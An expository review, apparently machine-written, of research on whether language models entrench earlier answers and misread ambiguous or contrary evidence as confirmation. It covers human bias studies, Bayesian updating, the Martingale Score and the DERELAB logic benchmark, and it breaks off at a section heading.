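# Whether language models read ambiguous evidence as confirming answers they already gave

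## What it means to read ambiguous evidence as confirmation

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. People use these models to answer questions, and they often supply more material after the first answer, such as a test result, a second document or an objection. Psychologists use the term confirmation bias for several ways in which people favour what they already believe when they gather or weigh evidence. Researchers now ask whether language models share one of these biases: whether a model that has answered a question treats new information that doesn't settle it as support for its answer.

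The question arises because a chat model's earlier answers are ordinarily part of its input. The model does not retain previous turns itself, so the application keeps a transcript, with each message labeled as the user's or the model's, and supplies it for each new reply. Suppose a user asks which of two diagnoses fits a patient, receives the answer A, and then pastes in a laboratory report. The model assesses the report with A still in its input. Here A is a *commitment*, meaning an answer that the model has already given, or that the transcript attributes to it, and that is still in the input when the model judges something new.

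A commitment of this kind is only text, so an experimenter can delete it, or change the A to a B, and submit the same laboratory report again. Psychologists can't do this with a person who has made up their mind. Experimenters can also deliberately keep earlier answers out of the input. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases and found evidence of each bias in at least some models. They collected the control and treatment answers in two independent calls, so neither answer was in the input when the model produced the other. This isolates the effect of a change in wording. To measure the effect of a commitment, experimenters have to leave the earlier answer in and vary it.

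### Four behaviours under one name

If the laboratory report arrives and the model still answers A, we can learn little from that answer alone, because at least four behaviours could produce it. People often call all of them confirmation bias.

The model may simply have kept its answer. This *persistence* doesn't show how the model interpreted the report. Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, an economic treatment of the subject, set aside the case of a person who forms a firm view and then stops paying attention. They describe an experiment by Bruner and Potter in which about 90 people watched blurred pictures come slowly into focus. Fewer than a quarter of those who started from a severe blur eventually identified the pictures, compared with more than half of those who started from a light blur. Early wrong guesses got in the way of later, better information, but this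 could have happened without anyone taking the sharper picture as support for their guess.

Or the model may have noticed that the report counts against A but *given contrary evidence too little weight*. The mechanism for this is fairly well described in people. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that participants spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and ended up judging them weaker.

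*Confirmatory reading* means judging ambiguous evidence to favour an answer because one is committed to that answer. Ambiguous evidence is information open to more than one reading. It includes mixed findings, inconclusive findings, and *uninformative evidence*, which is equally likely whether the answer is right or wrong. A model shows confirmatory reading only if its commitment to an answer changes how it judges the same evidence. If it takes a laboratory report to favour A no matter what it answered earlier, it may be misreading the report, but its commitment is not the cause.

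Finally, a model that can search or run tests may have *looked only for supporting evidence* but read what it found fairly. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge call this "confirmation bias", and they call arguing against unwelcome evidence "disconfirmation bias". Rabin and Schrag's "confirmatory bias" is mainly about misreading evidence. Two papers that both report confirmation bias can therefore have found largely unrelated things.

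### Bayes's rule and a belief of 0.75

A little arithmetic keeps these behaviours apart. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, then fits on one line:

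new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A language model's "belief" in an answer can simply mean the probability it assigns to that answer. Researchers can ask the model for this probability, or they can calculate it themselves from the probabilities of the model's possible outputs.

Uninformative evidence has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so a model that gives A a probability of 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1, should still give it 0.75 after seeing four uninformative items. If the model misreads each item as mildly favourable, with a ratio of 1.5, the first misreading raises the probability only to 0.82. After the fourth, the odds are 3 × 1.5⁴, or about 15 to 1, and the probability is 0.94, although the model has learned nothing about whether A is true. If the transcript had instead shown a commitment to B, held with the same initial confidence, misreading the same four items in B's favour would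 have lowered the probability of A from 0.25 to about 0.06.

A model can keep its answer without reading ambiguous evidence as confirmation. Suppose an item counts against A, with a likelihood ratio of 1/3. An *ideal Bayesian observer*, meaning a calculated reasoner that changes its belief exactly as far as the likelihood ratio requires, moves from odds of 3 to 1 in favour of A to even odds. A model that treats the ratio as 1/1.5 ends at 2 to 1, so its belief in A falls, but it gives the contrary evidence too little weight. If the true ratio is 1/2, the correct odds are 1.5 to 1, so A is still the better answer and Bayes's rule recommends keeping it. Counting how often a model changes its answer is therefore a poor measure of confirmatory reading.

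Changes in belief are often easier to compare using the logarithm of the odds. On this *log-odds* scale, multiplication becomes addition, so a misread item with a ratio of 1.5 adds the same amount (about 0.41, in natural logarithms) whatever the starting belief. The same item changes plain probability less when the belief is near 0 or 1, so comparing confident and unconfident models by changes in probability is misleading.

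One possible source of a ratio of 1.5, when the item contains no information, is what Rabin and Schrag call hypothesis-based filtering. A person interprets an unclear item in light of a prior belief, which can be sensible, but then mistakenly counts that interpretation as independent of the belief. For example, a teacher marking an unclear exam answer may reasonably use what she knows of the student to work out what the student meant. If she then treats the good mark as fresh evidence that the student is good, she has counted her earlier opinion twice.

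### What people do with mixed evidence

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) made the idea famous with an experiment in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. From 151 undergraduates who had filled in a questionnaire, they chose 24 who supported capital punishment and believed it deters crime, and 24 who held the opposite views. Each student read about two studies, one with results in favour of deterrence and one with results against it, along with criticisms of each. The two groups then reported moving in opposite directions. On a scale from −8 to +8, supporters reported moving an average of 1.5 points further towards capital punishment, and opponents an average of 1.7 points further away.

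This result is weaker than its fame suggests. The students estimated how much their own minds had changed, and people may not be good at that. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that people who see mixed evidence do really shift from a moderate position to a more extreme one, but infrequently. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large survey experiments that randomly assigned the information people saw, including one on gun control with 2,122 participants. People moved in the direction of the information, if they moved at all. That is strong evidence against backlash, where contrary information strengthens a belief. Reading an ambiguous item as confirmation is a milder effect, and it could still occur among people who show no backlash.

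Choosing participants by their existing opinions also creates a problem, which Rabin and Schrag credit the economist Jeff Ely with pointing out. Some people may always have been disposed to read this sort of study one way and some the other, whatever they currently believe. The two groups' opinions would then move further apart even if their current beliefs had no effect on how they read the study. For this reason Rabin and Schrag give more weight to an experiment by Darley and Gross, who created the first impression themselves. Seventy undergraduates assessed a nine-year-old girl's schoolwork after seeing her in either a well-off suburb or a poor city neighbourhood. Those who saw only this gave slightly different estimates of her reading level, 4.29 school grades for the suburb and 3.90 for the city. Others in each group also watched an identical video of the girl answering questions with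 mixed success, and their estimates were 4.67 and 3.71, so seeing the same ambiguous performance more than doubled the gap.

Like Darley and Gross, an experimenter who edits a model's transcript can use random assignment. If the experimenter assigns the commitment at random, a difference in how the model reads the next item has to come from the commitment.

More recent studies of people suggest that the effect is real but modest. In *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017) had over 600 people read summaries of real research on climate change and the death penalty and say which way each summary pointed. The correlation between prior belief and biased interpretation was typically about 0.1. More than half of the participants moved further from the average belief on at least one topic, but the spread of beliefs across the whole group grew significantly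 only for climate change. In *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) found evidence that clients use unclear signals to confirm their first impression of a financial adviser.

### How misreading accumulates

Rabin and Schrag contribute a formal model of an agent with this fault. The agent starts undecided between two hypotheses, A and B, and receives a series of signals. Each signal points to the true hypothesis with probability θ, which is between a half and one. When a signal contradicts the hypothesis the agent currently favours, the agent misreads it as agreeing with probability q. The agent never misreads a signal that does agree, does not know that it misreads any, and applies Bayes's rule correctly to the signals as it perceives them. It is an ideal Bayesian observer when q is 0, but when q is 1 it always favours the hypothesis that the first signal supported.

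Suppose the agent has come to believe the false hypothesis. It perceives a confirming signal when the signal is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − θ, or when it misreads a correct signal, which happens with probability qθ. If these probabilities add up to more than a half, the agent's belief tends to move further from the truth. For signals that are right 60 per cent of the time, a misreading rate above one in six is enough. Rabin and Schrag show that the agent may then end up almost certain of the wrong answer even after an infinite number of signals.

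A second result is that the same bias can make an agent overconfident or underconfident, depending on the history of signals. Set θ to 0.6 and q to 0.5, and consider an agent that has perceived three signals for A and two for B, so that its own odds on A are 1.5 to 1. If the three A signals came first, an outside observer who knows about the bias and sees the agent's perceptions will suspect that some of them were really B signals. The observer's odds on A are about 0.87 to 1, so the observer favours B while the agent favours A. If the two B signals came first, the agent must have overcome its own bias to reach A, and the observer's odds on A are nearly 2 to 1. An agent that has only recently changed its mind therefore tends to be underconfident, and overconfidence alone is an unreliable sign of the bias.

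This agent misreads signals that contradict its belief, whereas the example of 0.75 and 0.94 concerned items with no content. The model of Fryer and colleagues is closer to that example. In their model, a signal is clearly *a*, clearly *b*, or ambiguous, written *ab*. The agent interprets each ambiguous signal according to its current belief and stores only the interpretation. The sequence *a, b, ab, ab, a, ab, b, b* contains two clear signals for A and three for B. An agent that starts out leaning towards A reads the three ambiguous signals as *a*, so it remembers five signals for A and three for B.

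Fryer and colleagues show that this habit can be close to optimal for an agent that must interpret what it sees, can keep only the interpretation, and cares mostly about the near future. This justification is weaker for a language model in an ordinary conversation, because the original item usually stays in the transcript next to whatever the model wrote about it. The justification applies again if the application has replaced a long conversation with a summary.

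### When distrust looks like bias

A reasoner can also depart from the textbook answer for good reasons. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that groups' views can move apart on the same evidence even when everyone evaluates it without bias. Doubt about the source can also be a good reason, and Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, work out which departures such doubt can justify.

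Their agent only partly believes what it is told about a source's reliability. It gives that account a weight τ, its degree of trust, gives the remaining 1 − τ to an alternative theory of where the signals come from, and applies Bayes's rule to the blend. One of their examples is a student who receives feedback from an adviser. Suppose the adviser's verdicts are right 80 per cent of the time, as stated, but the student gives equal weight to the theory that they are coin tosses. The student then treats them as 65 per cent reliable.

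If the student is already 90 per cent sure that the research is good, an unfavourable verdict is much more surprising under the stated account than under the coin-toss theory. The student's trust in the stated account therefore drops from 0.5 to about 0.34, and confidence in the research falls only to 0.83, whereas a fully trusting student's would fall to 0.69. A favourable verdict raises trust instead. Averaged over the verdicts that a student with this prior should expect from the real adviser, confidence rises slightly, from 0.90 to about 0.914. Noor and Yang use the term *confirmatory updating* for this tendency of strong beliefs to grow stronger on average. Every step follows Bayes's rule, given the student's doubts about the stated account, even though the result looks like prejudice from outside.

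Their analysis separates confirmatory updating from confirmatory reading of mixed evidence, and distrust can produce the first without the second. They define confirmatory reading as a case where a pair of signals, one for a given answer and one against it, raises the agent's belief in that answer. This does not happen for the student above. One favourable and one unfavourable verdict have the same probability, 0.65 × 0.35, whether the research is good or mediocre, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the student's belief does not change.

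Under some assumptions about the source, a mixed pair of signals is informative. A mixed pair is most likely when the source is equally likely to give either signal, so it favours whichever answer would bring the source closer to even odds. This doesn't depend on what the agent already believes. If two agents make the same assumptions about the source, they must read the mixed pair as favouring the same answer, even if one is convinced of A and the other of B. Each can read it in their own favour only if their assumptions about the source differ according to what they believe.

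This gives the study of language models a fairly sharp criterion. General wariness about sources may explain why a model discounts a report that contradicts its answer, but not why it reads an uninformative report as favouring A when the transcript shows A, and as favouring B when an experimenter has changed the A to a B. Anyone defending the model as rational would have to explain why its earlier answer should change its view of where the report came from. Such an explanation may exist in particular cases. Fryer and colleagues concede that no experiment can strictly rule out Bayesian updating, because one can always credit the reasoner with a richer picture of the world.

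### Three positions on language models

One view is that models entrench their first answer, so that later changes of belief tend to favour it. A second is that models over-trust their own answers, becoming more confident merely from seeing what they chose (choice-supportive bias), but over-react when something contradicts them. A third is that an earlier answer is just more context, and affects the model much as the same words would if they came from anyone else. To distinguish these views, researchers can show a model an answer, then an uninformative item, then a contradiction, and measure how far the log-odds of the answer move at each step, labelling the answer sometimes as the model's own and sometimes as another person's. If models entrench their first answer, the log-odds should rise at the uninformative item. If they over-trust their own answers, the log-odds should rise when the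 model sees its own answer and fall too far at the contradiction. If an earlier answer is just more context, the label should make no difference.

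## The case that models entrench their first view

If models entrench their first answer, a model that leans towards A will tend to reason its way further towards A, and will then keep that answer despite a fact that should overturn it. Two studies best support this claim, one for each half. Neither is mainly about ambiguous evidence, so it also matters how far their results apply to such evidence.

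### Why a rational change of belief has no predictable direction

It's hard to tell entrenchment from good reasoning in a single case, because a model that becomes more confident in an answer may have found a good argument for it. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for a pattern across many questions. It defines belief entrenchment as a systematic tendency to change beliefs in the direction of existing leanings, whatever the evidence, and detects it using a general fact about rational belief.

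Before seeing new evidence, a rational reasoner should expect its belief to stay the same on average, even if the evidence is certain to change it. If a forecaster at 0.75 expected tomorrow's news to move her to 0.80 on average, she would already have reason to be at 0.80 today. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.75 and is about to see a test that is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer is true. Given what the model believes, a result for A has a probability of 0.65 and would raise its belief to about 0.92. A result against A has a probability of 0.35 and would lower its belief to about 0.43. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.75.

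Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. With *b* for the belief before the evidence and Δ*b* for the change, the property is:

E[Δ*b* | *b* = *p*] = 0, for every starting belief *p*

A tester can check this property without knowing the source or strength of the evidence. Economists value it for this reason, and *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) bases a statistical test for Bayesian updating on it.

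He and colleagues turn the property into a regression. For each question they record the belief before and after some reasoning, and they fit a straight line:

Δ*b* = β₀ + β₁*b* + error

The fitted slope β₁, called the *Martingale Score*, is the covariance of Δ*b* and *b* divided by the variance of *b*. If the martingale property holds, the average change is zero at every starting belief, so the covariance and the slope are also zero. A score of 0.1 means that the average change tends to be 0.08 higher for a belief starting at 0.9 than for one starting at 0.1. If the line crosses zero at 0.5, the first belief rises to 0.94 on average and the second falls to 0.06. A negative score means that beliefs tend to move back towards the middle, as happens when a model over-reacts to new evidence.

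Confirmatory reading would produce a positive score, but so would some other habits. A model that gives all evidence too little weight will, like Noor and Yang's distrustful student, grow more confident on average in what it already believes. A model that starts out underconfident can also score positive. The formula uses the reasoner's own expectation, so the test works on real questions only if the starting beliefs are roughly right. If a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to events that happen nine times in ten, sound evidence will tend to raise its estimate, and the slope will be positive even though the model reads the evidence fairly.

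### Scores in forecasting, argument and paper review

He and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and R1, and Llama 4 Maverick and Scout. The first group of questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket. The second group consisted of posts from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people state an opinion and invite counterarguments. In the third group, which used material from the website OpenReview, the model played a conference official who accepts or rejects a machine-learning paper after reading its abstract and reviews.

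In the main condition, the model reasoned step by step in writing (chain of thought). A separate "judge" model, GPT-4o, read the steps and gave a probability for the answer after each one. The researchers also varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the question. They instructed the model to argue only for its existing belief in one condition, instructed it to be critical of its prior opinion in another, and used no system prompt in the third. Six models, three kinds of question and three prompt conditions make 54 chain-of-thought settings.

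The score was positive in 51 of the 54 cases, and in 48 of these it differed significantly from zero. For the same model and prompt, it was always higher on ChangeMyView than on forecasting. He and colleagues report averages of 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for ChangeMyView and 0.086 for paper review. The paper review figure matches the average of the absolute scores, while the average of the signed scores is about 0.057. Each score covers one step of reasoning, so the drift over a whole answer can be larger.

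The pattern is broad, and it is also associated with worse predictions. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened. Lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 scores 0.25. On forecasting questions with chain of thought, settings with a Martingale Score near zero had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25, while settings with a Martingale Score around 0.04 did worse than always predicting 0.5. This counts against the explanation that models merely start out underconfident, since correcting underconfidence should improve accuracy. But the link is a correlation between settings, although He and colleagues describe it as causal, and they found no such link for paper review. Across all their data, reasoning moved beliefs slightly towards the truth more often than away from it.

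If the score measures entrenchment, a system prompt telling the model to argue only for its existing belief should raise it a lot. On forecasting questions, the average roughly doubled, from 0.031 without a system prompt to 0.062. But on paper review, the same instruction produced the only three negative scores in the 54 settings, including −0.149 for DeepSeek V3. One-sided reasoning may start so close to 0 or 1 that the belief can't move much further, but then extreme entrenchment can produce a low score. The instruction to be critical made little difference to the overall average, which was 0.072 with it and 0.075 without a system prompt.

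He and colleagues also had each model debate a copy of itself. On forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative, and none differed significantly from zero. On paper review, all 18 were positive, averaging about 0.14, so debate did not reduce the drift on every task.

### Whether the judge could produce the slope

The researchers inferred the models' beliefs from GPT-4o's readings of the text, and errors in those readings could create a slope even if the beliefs did not drift.

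Random error can't explain positive scores, because it pushes the slope down. Suppose the judge reads a starting belief of 0.70 as 0.75. The measured change that follows will then be 0.05 too low. Over many questions, this error creates a negative relationship between starting beliefs and later changes, even if the reasoner is rational. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, worked out the size of this effect. If the errors have variance σ² and the true beliefs have variance V, the expected slope for a rational reasoner is −σ²/(V + σ²) instead of zero. When they simulated an ideal Bayesian observer and added noise to its beliefs, they got a score of −0.035. In economics, *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020) makes a similar point about surveys: even a tiny error in people's reported beliefs will make a direct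 test wrongly reject rationality. So if noise were the only problem with the judge's readings, the true scores in He and colleagues' study would be higher than the published ones.

An error that always goes in the same direction is more worrying. A step-by-step answer often opens by restating the question and listing considerations, and commits to a conclusion only at the end. A judge may therefore assign the tentative opening a probability closer to 0.5 than it assigns the finished text, even when the model's own probability for the answer has not changed.

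A calculation that is not in He and colleagues' paper shows how small this error could be. Suppose the model's belief stays fixed at *b*, and the judge reads the later text correctly but reads the earlier text as 7 per cent closer to the midpoint, at 0.5 + 0.93(*b* − 0.5). The judge then reads a steady belief of 0.80 as 0.779 at first. The apparent change is 0.07(*b* − 0.5), and its slope on the judge's first reading is 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. That equals the reported average without a system prompt, even though the belief hasn't changed. Since the published scores are per step, the same shrinkage would have to recur at every step. Over five steps, the judge would have to read the steady belief of 0.80 as 0.71 at the outset. That is a larger misreading, though it doesn't seem far-fetched for an answer that begins by laying out both sides.

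The judge's instructions make this kind of error more likely. GPT-4o had to read each step along with the ones before it, then give the probability by its own assessment, as an independent observer. Its probabilities therefore show how far the text had persuaded GPT-4o, and the model that wrote the text might have answered differently at that point. Reading an argument for A will often make a reader more confident in A, whether or not the writer became more confident.

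He and colleagues checked the judge against two human evaluators, on 20 and 18 problems, and found correlations of 0.88 and 0.72. Other language models agreed with it at about 0.75 to 0.78. These checks make it unlikely that the readings are arbitrary, but they can't detect shrinkage, because judges that all read tentative openings as closer to 0.5 will still agree with each other.

The models seem to argue more confidently for their initial view as they write, but it is less certain whether they also come to believe it more strongly. They receive no new information along the way. Even in the paper reviews, all the reviewers' comments were in the prompt from the start. He and colleagues note that they studied how models handle their own reasoning, not outside evidence, so their result can't show that a model reads an inconclusive report as support.

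### The same score when data arrive from outside

Akke and colleagues did apply the score to outside evidence. They asked five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose experiments in areas such as protein engineering and the optimisation of chemical reactions. After each batch, the model received measured results from a published dataset and chose again, usually for ten rounds. A judge model read the reasoning and estimated the probability that the tested model assigned to each ingredient or setting being part of the best combination. The researchers also inferred the models' beliefs from the experiments they chose, and the two estimates agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76.

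To remove the effect of noise, the researchers used the belief from one round earlier as a stand-in for the current one. The error in that earlier reading is unrelated to the error in the latest change, so noise no longer lowers the slope. On the simulated ideal observer, this correction moved the score from −0.035 to 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero.

After the correction, the language models' scores were still negative in every round. The models over-reacted to the data, and their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first set of results as after later ones. This happened whether the prompt gave full chemical names, gave generic labels, or disguised the problem as a choice among things like cars and birds. Rich prior knowledge therefore did not make the models stick to their first view.

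The two studies differ in their models, tasks and judges, so the presence of outside data may not be the only reason their results have opposite signs. A belief about which solvent works best may also be easier to give up than an answer to a simple question. Still, these results seriously weaken the case for generalising from drift in a model's own reasoning to how it treats new evidence.

### Logic conversations in made-up words

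The other half of the case, that models hold on to an answer against contrary facts, rests on a test in which the model gives plain answers and receives new facts. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) built a program that generates conversations about *defeasible reasoning*, in which a conclusion follows from general rules but an exception can overturn it. For example, birds generally fly, so a new bird probably flies, but learning that it is a penguin overturns that conclusion. The program invents names such as Kitylu and Deraw so that models can't rely on what they know about penguins.

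A conversation of this kind might begin with the rules that red objects are generally cubic and cubic objects are generally heavy, and the fact that the Kitylu is red. Asked whether the Kitylu is heavy, the model should answer "yes". It then receives further facts one at a time, and after each one it answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" again, based on whether the information so far supports the conclusion. A separate procedure traces the chain of rules to find the correct answer at each step. The system prompt includes an instruction to output only the answer word.

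Sadhu and colleagues call this format default reasoning. In a second format, inheritance reasoning, properties pass down a hierarchy of categories unless something blocks them. The researchers generated 900 conversations across the two formats, with 18,390 questions, and tested nine models. They ran one of these, Qwen3-32B, with and without its reasoning mode, in which it writes out extended reasoning before it answers.

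They then sorted the new facts according to the model's own previous answer and the effect that each fact should have had:

| Condition | Previous answer | New fact | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | yes | supports the conclusion | keep "yes" |
| C2 | yes | defeats the conclusion | give up "yes" |
| C3 | no | sounds negative but changes nothing | keep "no" |
| C4 | no | neutral, and changes nothing | keep "no" |
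| C5 | unknown | points one way or the other | revise accordingly |

The main measure, the *bias gap*, is accuracy in C1 minus accuracy in C2. A model has a gap of zero if it handles facts that support its view and facts that contradict it equally well.

| Model | Accuracy in C1, default | Accuracy in C2, default | Gap, default | Gap, inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 0.94 | 0.25 |
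| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 97.8% | 38.1% | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 54.9% | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 95.0% | 86.8% | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning mode | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-4-MoE | 95.4% | 96.1% | −0.01 | 0.31 |

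When a new fact overturned the conclusion GPT-5.1 had just endorsed, the model gave the correct new answer only about one time in thirty. Most of the other gaps are also large, and 17 of the 19 that Sadhu and colleagues could test were statistically significant. Overall accuracy was stable when they regenerated the easier conversations 20 times, and replacing the invented names with real ones made no consistent difference to accuracy in default reasoning.

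Reasoning mode nearly closed the gap for Qwen3-32B, from 0.67 to 0.01 in default reasoning and from 0.30 to 0.07 in inheritance. This doesn't fit well with the idea that reasoning entrenches a model. He and colleagues' study also found that DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, drifted the least. Without this mode, Qwen3-32B may have kept "yes" because it had no room to work through the rules, rather than because of a bias toward that answer. However, GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model, and its gap in default reasoning was 0.67.

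### Other ways to get a large gap

The correct answer in C1 is always "yes", and in C2 it is always something else. A program that answered "yes" to everything, or one that repeated its last answer without reading the new fact, would therefore score 100 per cent in C1 and zero in C2, a gap of 1.0. GPT-5.1's scores in default reasoning were close to this, at 97.0 and 3.5 per cent.

A mirrored condition, in which the model has answered "no" and a new fact should change the answer to "yes", would distinguish these explanations. A model that prefers "yes" would do well, and one that sticks to its previous answer would do badly. None of the five conditions or the additional experiments in the appendices has this setup. C3 and C4 start from "no", but the correct response there is to keep that answer.

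Some indirect evidence counts against a plain preference for "yes". In the inheritance conversations, GPT-5.1 was right in 71 per cent of C2 cases, so it can give up a "yes". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share the human habit of agreeing with whatever a question suggests. He rephrased questions about legal texts that offered two options, such as "valid" or "void", as yes/no questions. In English, all five models he tested moved towards "no". Four of them did so even when the question was "Do you disagree ...?", where "no" means agreement. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern, and the models were older than GPT-5.1. This evidence makes a universal preference for "yes" unlikely, but it can't rule out one that appears in a long series of similar logic questions.

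A wrong answer in C2 might not be a "yes". GPT-5-mini was right in only 20 per cent of C2 cases in default reasoning. But Sadhu and colleagues also measured how often a model ended on its initial answer after the correct answer had changed, and GPT-5-mini did so only 2 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 48 per cent for Qwen3-32B without reasoning mode. GPT-5-mini may therefore often have moved from "yes" to "unknown", which counts as an error if the correct answer is "no". Some of the defeating facts state only that an object is an exception to a rule. If the Kitylu is an exception to the rule that red objects are cubic, and that rule was the only reason to think it heavy, "unknown" is a reasonable answer and does not show that the model stuck to its first view.

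The researchers also sorted the cases by what each model had previously answered, rather than assigning those answers. This leaves open the problem Jeff Ely raised about experiments on people with existing opinions. A model may misunderstand certain exceptions regardless of its earlier answer, and would then get C2 cases wrong even with that answer deleted from the transcript.

### How the models described the new facts

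In the default conversations, Sadhu and colleagues also asked the model after each new fact whether that fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it, or had no effect. The answers are more relevant to confirmatory reading because they concern how the model interpreted the evidence.

Most models identified contrary facts fairly well. In C2 cases, GPT-5-mini correctly labelled the new fact as weakening the conclusion 95 per cent of the time, Llama-3.1-70B 85 per cent and Qwen3-32B 80 per cent, but all three usually gave a wrong answer about the conclusion itself. Sadhu and colleagues call this pattern "know-but-don't-output". It suggests that the models persisted in their answers despite the contrary fact, rather than taking it as confirmation.

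Even this may overstate the inconsistency for two of the three models. If GPT-5-mini answered "unknown" and then labelled the fact as weakening the conclusion, the two replies are consistent. Llama-3.1-70B also answered "unknown" very often. It did so in 1,693 cases just before receiving a new fact that pointed one way or the other. Qwen3-32B is a clearer example of a model that kept an answer it had reason to drop.

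Sadhu and colleagues worried that a model might choose its label to fit the answer it had just given, so they ran six models again with the label question first. The bias gap stayed about the same for Gemma-4-31B and grew for the other five. It rose from 0.67 to 0.82 for Qwen3-32B, and to 0.26 for Gemma-4-MoE, which had shown no gap before. So the gap doesn't depend on the model stating its conclusion before it assesses the fact.

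The labels, however, became much less accurate. In C2 cases, Gemma-4-31B's rate of correct "weaken" labels fell from 97 to 26 per cent, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80 to 41 per cent. Sadhu and colleagues infer that the original figures exaggerated how well these models understood the new fact before they answered. That seems right, but correct "strengthen" labels in C1 also fell steeply (from 75 to 31 per cent for Qwen3-32B), so the models had become worse at labelling in general, not only when the correct label was "weaken". The published rates count only correct labels, so they don't show whether the wrong labels in C2 were mostly "no effect", which would mean the models missed the relevance of the new fact, or mostly "strengthen", which would be close to confirmatory reading. The six models in this rerun did not include GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, which had shown the widest split between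 label and answer.

The closest thing to uninformative evidence in these conversations is a new fact that doesn't change the correct answer. In hierarchies with several branches, a new fact may concern a branch that doesn't include the object in question. On the easier conversations, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer after 36 per cent of these facts and Llama-3.1-70B after 15 per cent. Every other model did so less than 5 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.1 less than 1 per cent. Keeping the same answer is correct here, but a model could do so either because it ignored the irrelevant fact or because it treated the fact as further support. The probabilities behind the answers could distinguish these two explanations. But Sadhu and colleagues report the absolute change in the correct answer's probability since the start of the conversation, so their figures don't show whether an irrelevant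 fact made a model more confident in its earlier answer.

The most suggestive evidence of confirmatory reading comes from C3, where the model has already answered "no" and then receives a negative-sounding fact that makes no difference, because an earlier fact has already defeated the conclusion. Llama-3.1-70B labelled such facts as weakening the conclusion 84 per cent of the time, Qwen3-32B 79 per cent (35 per cent in reasoning mode), and GPT-5.1 13 per cent. In these cases, the models treated a fact that made no difference as further support for their own "no". But they may simply have reacted to the negative wording, which is how Sadhu and colleagues interpret the result, and might have said "weaken" even if their previous answer had been "yes". The closest comparison is in the inheritance conversations, where a model that had answered "yes" sometimes received a negative fact about an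 unrelated branch. All models except Llama-3.1-8B switched to "no" less than 10 per cent of the time, so negative wording was rarely enough to overturn a "yes". However, the models had to give an answer in those conversations rather than a label, and a fact can seem to weaken a conclusion without overturning it.

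## The case that models over-trust their own answers and over-react to contradiction

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared how a model responds when its earlier answer is visible and when it is hidden, which Sadhu and colleagues did not do. They found that a model becomes more confident in an answer when it can see that it gave it, but loses too much confidence when an adviser disagrees. Users sometimes see the same chatbot defend one answer stubbornly and drop another at the first objection. On this account, a model can do both without misreading ambiguous evidence.

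### A quiz with the first answer shown or hidden

The main experiment asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. The model, which was Google's Gemma 3 12B in most of the analyses, answered with a letter. The researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two letters, rescaled so that confidence matched accuracy as closely as possible on a separate set of questions. Because they didn't ask the model how sure it was, measuring its confidence added nothing to the transcript.

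A second prompt then repeated the exchange, showing the model's first answer in half of the conditions and replacing the letter with "xx" in the other half. The prompt also described an adviser, supposedly another language model trained on the same data, and gave its accuracy, from 50 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. The adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had its own answer replaced with "xx". The researchers invented the adviser and assigned its answers and accuracy. The model then answered again. Two ways of showing the first answer, three kinds of advice and six accuracies made 36 conditions, and Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each.

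The researchers tracked confidence in the option that the model chose first, even if it ended up choosing the other one, and compared it with that of an ideal Bayesian observer. Suppose the model gives its own answer a probability of 0.75, and an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy disagrees. If the model is right, the adviser disagrees with probability 0.3. If the model is wrong, the adviser disagrees with probability 0.7. The new confidence should be:

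(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.225 / 0.400 ≈ 0.56

So the ideal observer keeps its answer by a small margin. If the same adviser agrees, confidence should rise to about 0.88. With blank advice it should stay at 0.75, whether or not the first answer is visible, because that answer adds no information beyond the probabilities it came from.

### The effect of seeing its own letter

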